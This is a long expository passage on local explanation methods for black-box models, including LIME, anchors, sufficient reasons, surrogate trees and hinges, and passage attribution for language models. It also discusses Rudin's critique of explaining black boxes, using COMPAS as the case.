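| Surrogate | R², all combinations equally likely | R², 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 4a + 3b | 0.625 | −0.05 |
| 0.48 + 6.4a + 6.2b | 0.22 | 0.86 |

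Near the input, the wide surrogate does slightly worse than a constant.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a general result of this kind. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, of any model in the simple family. They prove that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least *d*.

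To prove this, consider the input where the explanation fits worst. The error there is at least *d*, by the definition of *d*. Let the second neighbourhood be the straight line segment from the explained input to this worst-fitted input. Since the segment includes the worst-fitted input, its largest error is at least *d*.

For weighted sums of the four features, *d* is 4 when error is the absolute difference. The surrogate 4a + 3b + 2c + d leaves out 3ab + bc, whose absolute value is at most 4, and no other weighted sum has a smaller maximum error. The limiting local surrogate, 7a + 7b + 3c + d − 4, matches the model at (1, 1, 1, 1) and after any single flip. If a, b and c all flip, it returns −20 while the model returns −4, an error of 16.

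The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error, so an explanation could still have a small average error in the second neighbourhood. That neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody cares about or that can't exist. If the black box belongs to the simple family, *d* is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also doesn't imply that all explanation methods are equally good, because there is a best-fitting surrogate for any given neighbourhood and measure of error.

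Han and colleagues' experiments are more informative about ordinary use. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country, then altered the features each method had ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME and other methods that switch features off, or scale them towards zero, did best. When they added Gaussian noise, methods based on gradients at or around the input did best. The choice of neighbourhood can therefore determine which method does best in a comparison.

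### Smoothing as a choice of neighbourhood

For images, the plain gradient of a neural network often looks like static, with large values scattered over individual pixels. SmoothGrad, a popular remedy, averages the gradients over many copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. Han and colleagues show that, with enough samples, this gives the same weights as a least-squares linear fit to the model's outputs on the noisy images. As the noise shrinks, both approach the plain gradient. The amount of noise is therefore a bandwidth, and increasing it makes the picture smoother but widens the neighbourhood it describes.

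*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) treats this smoothing as a loss of faithfulness. It defines the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original model and those of the smoother surrogate that a method implicitly uses, summed over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Because the surrogate is usually unavailable, the paper estimates the gap from the change in expected frequency, which measures how much fine detail an explanation contains and is lower for simpler explanations.

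They tested a small convolutional network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its ReLU units return zero for negative inputs, which puts kinks in the model. They also trained a version with the kinks smoothed out. Both measures below are multiplied by 10,000.

| Network and explanation | Expected frequency | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
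| Smoother units, plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Smoother units, SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

The smoother network's own gradients are simpler than those SmoothGrad produces for the ReLU network, with no loss of fidelity. This helps a developer who can still retrain, but not someone who has to explain the original network, because the smoother network is a different model.

The estimated gap is a rough guide to faithfulness. For one network, it is the amount by which the expected frequency changed, so 0.286 and 0.104 have to add up to 0.390. Two explanations with equally fine detail have an estimated gap of zero even if they highlight different parts of the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage that shifting or rotating an explanation doesn't affect the measure, but this also means that an explanation can highlight the wrong corner of the image without increasing the gap.

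Even the exact gap measures error against the plain gradient. That is the right reference for someone who wants to know the effect of an infinitesimal change to the image. For changes the size of SmoothGrad's noise, the averaged gradient gives the better linear fit, so its distance from the plain gradient is not an error.

### What a reader needs to know about the neighbourhood

The claim that features a and b matter most in the four-feature model is incomplete without the probability that each feature changes. Together they account for 86% of the variation in the output if each feature has a one in ten chance of changing, and 62.5% if every combination is equally likely.

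A reader therefore needs to know how the software altered the input and how large the changes typically were, in units they understand. For a loan applicant, that means "income varied by about $2,000" rather than "bandwidth 0.1". The explanation should also report R² and the spread of the model's outputs, since a high R² may describe a region where the output hardly changes. If the software picks a separate bandwidth for each person, two applicants' weights for income may refer to changes of very different sizes, so comparing them would be a mistake.

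An applicant who plans to pay off half their debts needs an explanation that holds for a change that large, even if a narrower explanation would fit better. Very small regions also make it harder to audit a model from its explanations, because each explanation covers so few cases.

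## Rules, interactions and other forms of explanation

A surrogate can be a weighted sum, an if-then rule, a decision tree or a set of bent lines, and some of these can express interactions that no weighted sum can reproduce. More flexible surrogates usually give people more to read, though, so a fair comparison has to account for reading effort. In "Nothing Else Matters", Ribeiro and colleagues list effort as a third property of explanations, alongside precision and coverage.

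### Rules that fix the prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with an if-then rule, which they call an anchor. (The name has nothing to do with anchoring, the requirement that a surrogate exactly match the black box at the explained input.) The explained input x has to meet all the conditions in the rule A. The rule's precision is the probability that another input z gets the same label as x, given that z meets the conditions too:

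precision(A) = P[f(z) = f(x) | z meets A]

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95, or another threshold the user sets. Its coverage is the share of all perturbations that meet its conditions.

For example, a classifier rated the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor consisted of the words "not" and "bad". LIME gave "not" a positive weight in this sentence. A reader might conclude that the word is positive in general, but it wasn't positive in a second sentence, which contained "not good". The anchor applies only to sentences that contain both words.

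A short rule can be exact where a weighted sum isn't. In the four-feature model used earlier, the output is above 0 exactly when a and b are both 1, so the rule "a = 1 and b = 1" predicts the output's sign with certainty for the quarter of all inputs it covers. But the outputs for those inputs range from 6 to 14, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

With anchors, the user sets the precision instead of the length, and the length depends on the model.

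The number of possible rules doubles with every additional feature, so the software can't test them all. It starts with an empty rule, which every input meets, and tries adding each possible condition. It estimates each candidate rule's precision by generating perturbations that meet the rule's conditions and sending them to the black box.

Testing every candidate thoroughly would waste queries on poor ones. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an algorithm for multi-armed bandits, a problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. It samples only the candidate with the highest estimated precision and whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit, and stops when that upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first candidate's lower limit.

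Keeping only the best candidate at each step could lead to a dead end, so the search keeps ten. Among the rules that reach the required precision, it returns the one with the highest coverage. Since an extra condition can only reduce coverage, the software can discard any candidate that covers less than the best anchor found so far. The explanations in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

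The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of the input is perfectly precise. But as Koriche and colleagues point out, it isn't guaranteed to find a short one.

Length is a problem near a decision boundary. For one person in the census data, the model gave a probability of 0.57 for an income above $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions for a record with only twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases. Most of their other examples are much shorter. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, one rule applies to unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. The rule makes it easy to see that race and sex help to determine the prediction.

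### The experiments with anchors and LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users on three data sets (census incomes, rearrests and loans), with three models for each. A simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every new record was right 66% to 81% of the time. With anchors, which apply only when their conditions hold, the user was right 93% to 100% of the time, but the average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of the records.

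A more cautious user could apply a LIME explanation only when the surrogate's output is far from the boundary between the classes. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the cut-offs for this distance that made LIME as precise as the anchors, using test data that a real user wouldn't have. At those cut-offs, LIME covered about twice as many census records as anchors did, but anchors covered two to three times as many loans.

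They then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. For the census and rearrest data, each student predicted the model's output for ten new records before seeing any explanation, for ten more after one explanation, and for another ten after two. In another task, the students predicted how a model would answer questions about an image. They could always choose "I don't know". LIME explanations had at most five terms, and anchors had one to five conditions.

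| Task | Correct when answering: LIME | Anchors | Questions answered: LIME | Anchors | Seconds per prediction: LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, one explanation | 68% | 100% | 89% | 43% | 29 | 13 |
| Census, two explanations | 90% | 87% | 79% | 62% | 38 | 11 |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 98% | 98% | 55% | 25% | 25 | 14 |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 73% | 96% | 63% | 45% | 24 | 19 |
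| First image | 58% | 93% | 72% | 32% | 9 | 5 |
| Second image | 76% | 99% | 54% | 27% | 11 | 4 |

People were faster with anchors in all six comparisons, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. They were also usually more precise with anchors, but answered fewer questions. Multiplying precision by the share of questions answered gives a rough estimate of the share of all questions people got right. For the first census explanation, this is 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors, but LIME users also got about 28% of the questions wrong, while anchor users got none wrong.

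By this measure, LIME users got more questions right in every row of the table. After one explanation of the rearrest model, they answered more than twice as many questions as anchor users and were just as precise. Anchors are therefore better for someone who would rather have no prediction than a wrong one. The individual percentages are rough because the 26 participants were spread over several conditions.

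### Sufficient reasons and why short ones are hard to find

A sufficient reason is a rule without exceptions. It lists features whose current values fix the black box's label, whatever the values of the other features. In Koriche and colleagues' loan example, the six conditions that guarantee approval are a sufficient reason. The two conditions on income and debt alone leave an error of 2%, so removing that error triples the length of the rule.

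A probabilistic sufficient reason allows some error. Given a budget of K features, one looks for the set S that minimises

P[f(z) ≠ f(x) | z has the same values as x for the features in S]

This equals 1 minus the precision of a rule, so anchors are probabilistic sufficient reasons too. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, fix the precision and let the length vary.

Shortening a rule can increase its error much more than in the loan example. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an even number of six features are present, and each feature is present half the time. Even when five features are known, the answer depends on the sixth, so the error stays at 50% for every rule with up to five conditions and drops to zero with all six.

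Even with full access to the model, finding the best short rule is hard. Koriche and colleagues summarise the known results:

- For neural networks, deciding whether any rule with at most K features reaches a given precision is NP^PP-hard. The problem combines a search over possible sets of features with a count, for each set, of how many of the remaining inputs keep the label.
- For decision trees, it is NP-hard, even though a person can follow the tree's path for any single input.
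- For random forests and neural networks, the problem is also hard if one asks for certainty.
- For neural networks and decision trees with d features, it is NP-hard to find a rule whose length is guaranteed to be within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above zero. A rule that lists every feature is at most d times too long, so no efficient method can guarantee much better than that in the worst case, unless P = NP.

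Koriche and colleagues prove that the first of these results also holds for sparse linear explanations of neural networks. In the proof, they replace certain features with groups of K + 1 new ones that work like the six features above, so no explanation with K terms can give any information about them.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary models may be easier. Checking a given rule is also easy if an estimate will do. For example, a sample of 5,000 perturbations that meet the rule's conditions is usually enough to estimate an error rate of 2% to within about 0.4 percentage points. But even if a rule passes this check, a much shorter one might have done as well.

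### Weighted sums that match the explained output

A rule doesn't show how much each condition matters, and it is a poor fit for a model that returns a number, such as an interest rate. Koriche and colleagues therefore use an anchored weighted sum with at most K non-zero weights, including the constant. They want a low relevance error, meaning that the black box's output should change little among inputs that the surrogate scores the same as x. Since minimising this directly is hard, they minimise the fidelity error over the whole neighbourhood and prove that

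relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^K × fidelity error

A larger σ here means a narrower neighbourhood, the opposite of LIME's bandwidth. If each feature flips with probability p, then 1 + e^−σ equals 1 / (1 − p).

The proof uses the inputs with the same score as x. The surrogate gives each of them the output w · x, which anchoring makes equal to f(x), so its error on them equals the change in the black box's output. These inputs include every perturbation in which none of the listed features flips, so they make up at least (1 − p)^K of the neighbourhood. If their average error is R, they contribute at least (1 − p)^K × R to the fidelity error, and rearranging gives the bound.

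With K = 3 and 10% flips, the factor is 1 / 0.9³ = 1.37, so a fidelity error of 0.02 guarantees a relevance error of at most 0.027. If all combinations are equally likely, the factor is 2³ = 8 and the bound rises to 0.16. The bound does not work in reverse, because an explanation can have a low relevance error and still fit badly on inputs where the listed features change.

With five terms, LIME had a lower average fidelity error than the best anchored surrogate on 13 of the 16 data sets. On Cancer Drug Response, its error was half as large (0.009 against 0.018). But its relevance error was typically 1.3 times that of the anchored surrogate, and on Nomao it was 0.405 against 0.225. On the four data sets tested with different numbers of perturbations, LIME's relevance error with 100,000 perturbations was still higher than that of the anchored surrogates with 100.

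This comparison tests the choice of features more than the weights. An input can get the same score as x only if it has the same values for all the listed features, unless some weights cancel out. The relevance error therefore measures how well the list works as a rule, regardless of the sizes of the weights. LIME's lists made worse rules, but its lower fidelity error is still an advantage for a reader who wants to know how the output changes when the listed features change.

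The budget K counts yes-or-no conditions, not attributes. Koriche and colleagues split numerical attributes into up to four ranges, so two of five conditions could be about income. They note that this doesn't match how people think.

### Trees, neural trees and bent lines

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to one of several fixed outputs, called leaves. Because later questions can depend on earlier answers, a tree can express interactions. Trees are less suited to gradual effects. If the output increases linearly with one uniformly distributed feature, a weighted sum fits it exactly with one term, while a tree reaches an R² of 0.75 with two leaves and 0.94 with four.

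In *LIMEtree* (2020), Sokol and Flach fit one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. LIME explains each class separately, and its explanations can seem to contradict each other. Given enough leaves, a tree can match the black box on every combination of present and absent components. That may take 2^d leaves for d components, or 1,024 for an image with ten patches. A reader has to follow at most ten questions along the path for the explained input, but needs the rest of the tree to see what other changes would do. This guarantee doesn't extend to tabular data, where records in the same bins can have different outputs.

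Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, soften the tree's sharp splits. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbations and convert it into a small neural network, in which one layer represents the questions and the next represents the leaves. They then replace each sharp threshold with a smooth curve and train the network further to match the black box. The table gives the R² of three surrogates for a neural network with four hidden layers:

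| Data set | Linear | Decision tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree beats the ordinary tree on every data set and the linear surrogate on all but Ames Housing. The ordinary tree does much worse than the linear surrogate on Diabetes and Ames Housing, probably because the black box is close to linear on those two.

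The gain comes with lower stability, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure as the similarity of feature weights across repeated runs. On Digits, the similarity falls from 0.98 for the linear surrogate to 0.82 for the neural tree, though on most data sets the difference is small. They argue that more variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That may help a researcher who compares many runs, but not a loan applicant who receives the result of only one.

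They also write that soft splits don't make the tree harder to interpret, because one can still trace a path to a leaf. But with soft splits, several leaves can contribute to the output. At their setting, an input 0.1 above a threshold initially gives an activation of only about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a sharp split would give 1. Unless further training sharpens the splits, the path only approximates the surrogate, and the R² in the table describes the surrogate rather than the path. None of their three measures (fidelity, stability and smoothness between neighbouring inputs) includes how much a person has to read.

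Shrestha and colleagues use a surrogate built from hinges. For example, an income hinge at $40,000 is zero below that amount and rises with every dollar above it. A weighted sum of hinges gives a line that can bend, and products of hinges represent interactions between features. The user sets the maximum number of terms and how many features a product may combine.

On five data sets with three models each, this surrogate's error averaged 65% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement came from better sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that also samples close to the input but fits an ordinary linear surrogate, already had a 47% lower error than LIME. The hinges reduced LEMON's error by another 32% and helped most with random forests. But for a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default bandwidth, they raised LEMON's error from 0.228 to 0.287.

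To get one number per feature, Shrestha and colleagues add up the coefficients of all hinges that involve it. This can discard the information that improved the fit. Suppose the output is lowest at a blood pressure of 120 and rises by 1 for every unit in either direction. The surrogate has two hinges, each with a coefficient of 1, so the total is 2. A reader can't tell from this number that a patient at 140 should lower their blood pressure and a patient at 100 should raise it. Showing the bends would solve this, but each bend is another item to read.

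### Which passages a language model used

Language models often answer questions using documents that a user or a search system supplies as context. A sparse surrogate can estimate which passages of the context an answer depends on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced this approach in *ContextCite* (2024).

*AttriBoT* (2024) describes how the software removes a random selection of passages and runs the model once on the rest. It records how probable the original answer has become, without generating a new one. After repeating this with other selections, it fits a Lasso regression that predicts the recorded values based on which passages were present. Each passage's weight in the regression is its score.

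LIME usually fits probabilities, but ContextCite fits log-odds, which can take any value. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the same procedure to single tokens (words or parts of words), describes log-odds as a more natural target for a linear model. This makes the weights harder to read, though. Removing a passage with a weight of 2 lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.12, but one of 0.99 only to 0.93.

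Removing one passage at a time takes 100 extra runs for 100 passages. The Lasso can work with fewer runs than there are passages, because a model often relies on only a few of them for a given answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this with the language model Llama-3-8B on 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions. They counted a passage as relevant to a sentence of the response if removing it changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. Few passages were relevant, so a small number of runs was enough for a faithful surrogate.

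The strength of the Lasso penalty, rather than a fixed K, determines how many passages get a non-zero weight, so the explanation can vary in length from one answer to the next.

A smaller language model can also replace the original for scoring passages by removing them one at a time. The experiments in *AttriBoT* show that the smaller the substitute, the less its scores agree with the original's. Saving computation this way can therefore reduce fidelity, even if the explanation is no shorter.

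Suppose an answer needs two passages, one that names a company's founder and one that gives the founder's birthplace. The output is 1 if the model can still support the answer and 0 if it can't. If each passage is present half the time, the best weighted sum gives each a weight of 0.5 and has an R² of 0.67. If instead both passages contain the full answer, so either one is enough, the best weights and R² are the same. A reader of the weights therefore can't tell whether the answer needs both passages or only one.

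Removing one passage at a time distinguishes the two cases, but the resulting scores are misleading in the second. Removing either passage alone has no effect, so both get a score of zero, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

A surrogate with a product term fits both cases exactly. If a and b each equal 1 when the corresponding passage is present and 0 when it is absent, the first case is ab and the second is a + b − ab. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, fit sparse sums of this kind, whose terms can combine several parts of the input, to language models. ProxySPEX first fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs and then extracts the important interactions from the trees.

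Interactions enlarge the search, since a context of 100 passages also contains 4,950 pairs. Identifying five important terms takes about 26 bits of information if they are all single passages and about 55 if pairs are allowed, so the minimum number of queries roughly doubles.

Koriche and colleagues propose adding products of features to their anchored surrogates as well. When features are coded as −1 and +1, their products are also −1 or +1, so the same software can treat each product as another feature. For K terms that are each a product of up to q features, the exponent in their bound rises from K to qK. With three pairs and a 10% flip rate, the factor is 1.88, compared with 1.37 for three single features. They leave open how many more perturbations this would require.

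### Fidelity, length and kind of claim

| Form | Length | Fidelity | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate (LIME) | K terms | R² of 0.24 to 0.89 in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's tests | How much each feature changes the output on average in the neighbourhood |
| Anchored linear surrogate | K terms | Error of 0.001 to 0.224 with five terms | The same, with contributions that add up to this output |
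| Anchor | As many conditions as the precision requires | 93% to 100% precision on 1% to 29% of records | When the model will almost always give the same label |
| Sufficient reason | Up to all features | Exact where it applies | When the model will always give the same label |
| Decision tree | One path, or the whole tree | R² of 0.40 to 0.89 in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's tests | The approximate output for each set of answers |
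| Neural tree | As for a tree, with blurred splits | R² of 0.52 to 0.96 in the same tests | Roughly the same as for a tree |
| Hinges | One term per bend or product | Error 32% below that of a linear surrogate with similar sampling | Where a feature's effect changes |
| ContextCite | Depends on the penalty | R² of 0.67 in the two-passage examples | How much each passage supports the answer |
| Sum with products | One term per feature or combination | Exact in the two-passage examples | Which features matter only together |

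In the table, only the R² figures for the linear surrogate and the two kinds of tree come from the same data, so the other figures can't be used to rank the forms. Of these comparisons, only the experiment with 26 students measured reading effort directly. Rules did better on speed and on avoiding wrong predictions, but the experiment didn't include trees, hinges or product terms. It is still unknown whether the higher fidelity of those forms helps a person who reads only five items.

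## The argument against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions

None of the forms of explanation compared above is guaranteed to be both short and exact on every input. Rudin argues that people should therefore use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She argues partly that interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes. The rest of her argument concerns the explanations themselves, and one could accept it even where a black box predicts better.

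Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. This definition fits a surrogate for the whole model better than it fits LIME, so some of her objections are weaker against local explanations.

### Whether an exact explanation would replace the model

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.

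This argument is convincing for a surrogate that covers all inputs, but a local explanation doesn't have to describe the whole model. For example, the rule "if a and b are both 1, the four-feature model's output is above 0" is true, even though it leaves out most of the model's behaviour.

Some neural networks even have exact linear explanations. A ReLU unit returns zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged. As long as no unit switches between the two, a network built from such units is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Almost every input therefore lies in a region where a linear surrogate can match the network perfectly, although the network as a whole is not linear. (For a classifier, this applies to the score that the network later converts into a probability.)

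These exact explanations are rarely short. A network with 100 inputs will usually give all 100 a non-zero weight, and cutting the list to five makes it inexact again. The reader also has to know where the region ends. Each unit must stay on its current side of zero, which adds one inequality, so a network with 1,000 units can need up to 1,000 inequalities to define the region. The region may also be tiny. If it only covers income changes of up to $50, the explanation doesn't show an applicant what an extra $5,000 would do.

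In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) make a similar complaint about gradients in general. Strictly speaking, a gradient describes "a domain of size 0", and it may be unstable and predict little. They prefer contrastive explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The software can find such a change by querying the black box, without approximating it.

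Rudin gives an example of this kind, in which a bank refuses a loan but would have granted it if the applicant had $1,000 less debt. She objects that the smallest change that would reverse the decision may differ between people, and that knowing it doesn't help anyone combine the prediction with facts outside the database, but she doesn't object that the statement is false. So "must be wrong" is too strong as a claim about all explanations, though it does apply to a list of five weights that stands in for a model with a hundred.

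The argument also applies differently to models that are black boxes only because a company keeps them secret. The formula of such a model may itself be a short and perfectly faithful explanation, but the company withholds it to protect its profits.

### Explanations that are right 90% of the time

Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with a black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and one therefore cannot trust the explanations or the black box.

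A surrogate's 90% fidelity measures how often its predictions agree with the black box's, not how often its reasons are correct. Suppose a surrogate gives the same label as a parole model for 900 of 1,000 prisoners. Whoever runs the software has both labels for every prisoner, so they can find the 100 mismatches and withhold those explanations. The 900 matches are more worrying because the surrogate may have reached some of those labels through features that the parole model never used, and the agreement score can't be used to tell how many. The share of wrong explanations could be well above 10%.

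A local surrogate with 90% agreement disagrees with the model on a tenth of the altered copies of one prisoner's record, rather than on a tenth of the prisoners. Anchoring can guarantee that the surrogate agrees with the model on the actual record, so that all its errors concern hypothetical cases. Those errors still matter to a prisoner who wants to know what would change the decision.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, separates these issues by proposing several tests that an explanation might have to pass. One, called *map*, requires the surrogate and the black box to give the same output for every input. LIME and SHAP fail this test. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement and LIME often did worse. But even perfect agreement would not solve the problem of the 900 matches.

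Another test, *elimination*, examines a single decision. Let b be the black box, X the full set of features, and I the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features taken from I

The condition is that removing any combination of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision unchanged. This answers part of Rudin's worry, because it can separate good explanations from bad ones case by case. Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captures it.

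The test is hard to run. With 10 unlisted features, there are 1,023 combinations to remove. It is also unclear what it means to remove a feature such as salary. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, a loan model can only evaluate people with valid salaries, so the software has to substitute another salary, and there is no obvious way to choose it. Whether an explanation passes may depend on which salary is substituted.

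Passing would also validate only the list of features, not their weights. For instance, if the decision is whether the four-feature model's output is above 0, a list of a and b passes at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), but the best two-term surrogate for the wide neighbourhood returns only half the true output there.

Sullivan also considers requiring only that a test succeed with some minimum probability. This could suit a developer looking for bugs or bias, since a tool that points to the right feature nine times out of ten is very helpful to someone who then investigates each lead. But a person refused parole gets one explanation and usually cannot investigate it. Sullivan writes that such users may want the actual reason for the decision rather than the most probable one.

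Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, assumes that the explanation is the only evidence that the model works. A hospital that has tested a model on thousands of patients also has the results of those tests.

### COMPAS and the wrong features

A more important misconception, according to Rudin, is that a surrogate that matches a model's outputs must use the same features as the model. Her example is COMPAS, a risk score that courts across the United States use in bail and parole decisions. The company Northpointe sells COMPAS and keeps its formula secret.

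In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. According to figures from the investigation quoted by the blog mathbabe (2016), among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

ProPublica also ran a statistical test that controlled for criminal history, recidivism, age and gender. Black defendants were still 77% more likely to get a higher risk rating for future violent crime, and 45% more likely to get one for future crime of any kind. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

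Rudin describes this test as a linear explanation model of COMPAS that depended on race, and says ProPublica wrongly concluded from it that COMPAS depends on race too. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the data sets she has worked with, so an explanation model can use race in place of them and still predict the scores fairly well.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of Northpointe's formula. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score is a weighted sum of a defendant's age, age at first arrest, and several subscales computed from a 137-variable questionnaire. People with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one should have the lowest score for their age. If the documentation is right, a plot of scores against age should have a straight lower edge.

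The edge they found was curved. They estimate that the general score falls by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 per year up to about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. Once they subtracted this curve, the remaining scores did not necessarily depend on race. They argue that ProPublica's test was invalid because it assumed age has a linear effect.

An invented population shows how this mistake can create an apparent effect of race. Suppose the score depends only on age, through the estimated curve. Half the people in group A are 20 years old and half are 60, while everyone in group B is 40. Both groups have an average age of 40, so a regression that is linear in age doesn't adjust for age between them. But the average score is −2.05 in group A and −2.24 in group B. The regression would estimate that people in group A score 0.19 higher than people of the same age in group B,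 although the formula doesn't use group membership. Sorting people into a few broad age bands can cause the same error, though usually a smaller one.

The reconstruction has weaknesses too. Rudin and colleagues lacked the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. They assumed that the score adds up separate contributions from its inputs, and that for most ages their data included someone with the lowest possible risk on every subscale. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS can verify their hypotheses. They conclude that COMPAS does not *necessarily* depend on race, which is weaker than saying that it doesn't.

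The curve for age also does not change ProPublica's error rates, which come from comparing scores with what defendants later did. Rudin and colleagues address those rates separately, showing that a model based entirely on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's chosen definition. Unequal error rates can therefore arise without race as an input, but they still affect defendants. The questionnaire also asks how hard it is for defendants to find a job above minimum wage compared with others. Rudin and colleagues consider this a direct proxy for socioeconomic status, so a formula that leaves out race can still use information related to it.

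Both sides could be partly right. ProPublica may have shown that COMPAS makes one kind of error more often about black defendants without having shown that the formula uses race. The evidence that it uses race was a surrogate fitted to the scores of real people, which can't show whether the formula itself does.

LIME can query the model it explains, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS. With that access, someone could change one questionnaire answer at a time and see how the score changed. If race were not an input, there would be no answer about race to change. The mistake Rudin describes is therefore much more likely when a surrogate is fitted to existing records than when it is fitted to perturbations that vary each feature independently.

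That advantage has limits. Outsiders can't query a secret model unless the company lets them. Perturbations that vary features independently describe some people who could not exist, while more realistic ones bring back the correlations between features. A dishonest developer can also exploit the difference between perturbations and real people. Sullivan cites work by Slack and colleagues, who hid a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP.

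### Missing information and a second model to check

An explanation can be accurate and still leave out too much to be useful. Rudin's example is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such maps show which parts of the image matter but not how the network uses them. People who demonstrate these methods often show only the map for the correct label, which hides the similarity.

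Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes the same gap in a heat map of a lung. A clinician sees a highlighted area and has to guess what about it affected the model's output. People tend to confirm what they already believe, so the clinician will probably assume that the model used whatever the clinician noticed.

This criticism is much weaker for tabular data. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out that an entry in a health record has meaning on its own, unlike a single pixel. An explanation that singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose level may be enough for a doctor to judge whether the prediction is sensible.

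COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who saw the full formula would notice the omission and could adjust for it, but one who saw only a list of five weighted features could not tell whether the model left out the crime's seriousness or gave it too little weight to make the list. The judge should add seriousness to the assessment if the model leaves it out, but doing so might count it twice if the model already includes it.

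Rudin also objects that a black box with an explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. An interpretable model needs no surrogate, but when an explanation of a black box looks odd, the fault may lie in the black box, the surrogate, or the choice of perturbations.

Errors in the data make this worse. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all questionnaires contain an error. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for a model with three entries. A five-term explanation lets a defendant check only five of the 130 entries. An error that raises the score a lot is more likely to appear among those five, but several errors with small effects could be left out.

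However, a second model that explains a black box can clearly help developers find faults. LIME's explanations helped students notice the husky classifier's reliance on snow. Rudin mentions a neural network for x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of equipment. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. Her objection is stronger when an organisation gives an explanation to a defendant or patient as the reason for a decision.

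### Whether explanations are like scientific models

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends LIME on the grounds that a false model can still teach people something true. Scientists use such models all the time. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the interactions between gas molecules, but students still learn something true from it about pressure and volume.

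In Fleisher's restatement, the critics argue that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and matches it imperfectly. They hold that anything with both defects probably gives no significant understanding, and conclude that surrogates probably give none. Fleisher accepts the claims about surrogates but rejects the general principle, because the ideal gas law has both defects and still gives significant understanding.

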